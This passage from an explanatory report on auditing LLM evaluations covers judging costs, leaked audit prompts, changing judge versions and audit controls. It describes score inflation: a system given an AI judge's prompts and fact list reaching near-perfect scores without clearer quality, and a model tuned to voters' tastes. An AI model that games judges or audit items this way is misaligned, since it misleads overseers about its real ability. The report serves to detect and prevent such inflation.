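| Up | Flat | Flat | Flat | Adaptation to the usual judge or its family |
| Up | Up | Flat | Flat | Adaptation to tastes that AI judges share |
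| Up | Up | Up | Flat | Answers that people like better but that are no more accurate |
| Up | Up | Up | Down | Better presentation at the cost of accuracy |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | Up | A real gain in accuracy that judges and readers don't notice |

"Flat" here means that the interval lies within the margin fixed in advance. A small study often can't distinguish "flat" from "up", in which case its result is inconclusive.

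### What it costs

Judging is the cheapest part of the comparison. Eleven models (one "before" and five each of the others), 805 prompts and two orders make 17,710 verdicts per judge. Lushtaku and colleagues list Gemma-4-31B at $0.25 per 1,000 verdicts, so using it as a judge would cost less than $5. Training costs more, since ten runs would use 320 to 640 processor-hours if each takes as long as Zephyr's. Human raters would need 60 hours to cast three votes on each of 400 pairs, at three minutes a vote.

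A developer who can't afford this can still save the "before" model, add one unrelated judge and run a few answer-key tests, all of which cost very little once the model exists. The human comparison should come next. About 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%, but detecting a preference of 55% with the same reliability takes nearly 800.

### Audit prompts that leak or become targets

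Once developers know the audit prompts, they can train for them too. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed how much such knowledge can raise scores, using Crucible, the researchers' own system for writing cited reports from retrieved documents. An AI judge checked each report for facts on a list that people had written without AI help. The researchers gave Crucible the judge's prompts, so that it could drop sentences the judge would reject, and then gave it the list. Its scores reached 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures. The researchers read one report from the ordinary system and one from the informed system, and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts.

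Perfect knowledge of the list is an extreme case, and the test covered only 19 report requests. But Dietz and colleagues point out that a developer may get part of the same advantage by accident, by using a model similar to the judge or prompts similar to the judge's. They recommend platforms that run the evaluation without showing developers the hidden material.

Rotating the audit items also helps. Koretz and Béguin suggest preparing several blocks of items, measuring their difficulty together at the start, and using a different block each year. A benchmark's operators could test the reference models on four blocks, then use one block at a time and publish each when they retire it, so that outsiders can check the prompts. Koretz and Béguin doubt that one could make the whole test unpredictable instead, because that would take a lot of writing and make scores hard to compare over time. They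 also note that everyone inside the system wants higher scores, and that an audit can only lower scores or leave them unchanged. This is a reason to have someone other than the developer write the audit prompts.

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz argues that hidden labels, panels of judges and varied prompts all fail eventually, because developers can build the same methods into their systems. Dietz recommends collecting new human judgments of current systems in every round of evaluation. Human judgment is harder to copy than a judge's prompt, but Dietz is too optimistic about it, since the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was tuned to human voters' tastes. New human judgments help most when the people making them can check the answers.

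### Judges that change between versions

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini review the same research papers. Acceptance rates fell by 52 percentage points between the Claude versions and 53 between the Gemini versions, while rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. The direction of such changes is hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that agreement with the reference scores rose between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then fell by more between 4.5 and 4.6.

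A new version of the judge does little harm to a before-and-after comparison if the same version grades both sets of answers. Subtracting an old published score from a new one is riskier. Developers should save all the answers, grade them together and report the exact version of the judge. A judge with public weights is safer, though Lushtaku and colleagues warn that hardware can still cause small differences. They also warn that people can pick whichever judge and settings make their method look best, so developers should settle on both before seeing any results. Yorke suggests naming a few alternative set-ups in advance and running each twice. Yang and colleagues would add tests for known biases and a record of how the software extracted each verdict.

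If the old judge is no longer available, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends having the new one grade a fixed set of old answers first. If all the scores have moved by the same amount, a simple correction is enough. If the answers' ranking has changed, the developer has to regrade everything. If the new judge does not distinguish between the answers, the developer should not use it for this grading.

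### Audits that miss the intended ability

A flat audit score may mean that the model did not improve, or that the audit can't detect the improvement. The null results in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* suggest that good audit items are hard to write. The developer can test the audit on models whose differences are known. A larger model from the same family should do better on both halves of the prompt pairs. If it does better only on the ordinary half, the audit prompts probably measure something else.

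A second control should raise the judged score without adding ability. The developer can ask the "before" model for long answers with headings, much as Dubois and colleagues asked models for more detail. The usual judge's score should rise, while the pass rate on the audit prompts should stay the same or fall. If the pass rate rises too, the audit would also miss inflation in the real comparison.

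Neither control covers abilities that nobody thought to include. An audit of single questions in English is enough to support a claim about single questions in English, but it would miss a loss in long conversations. The developer can add prompts for those conversations or limit the claim to what the audit tested.
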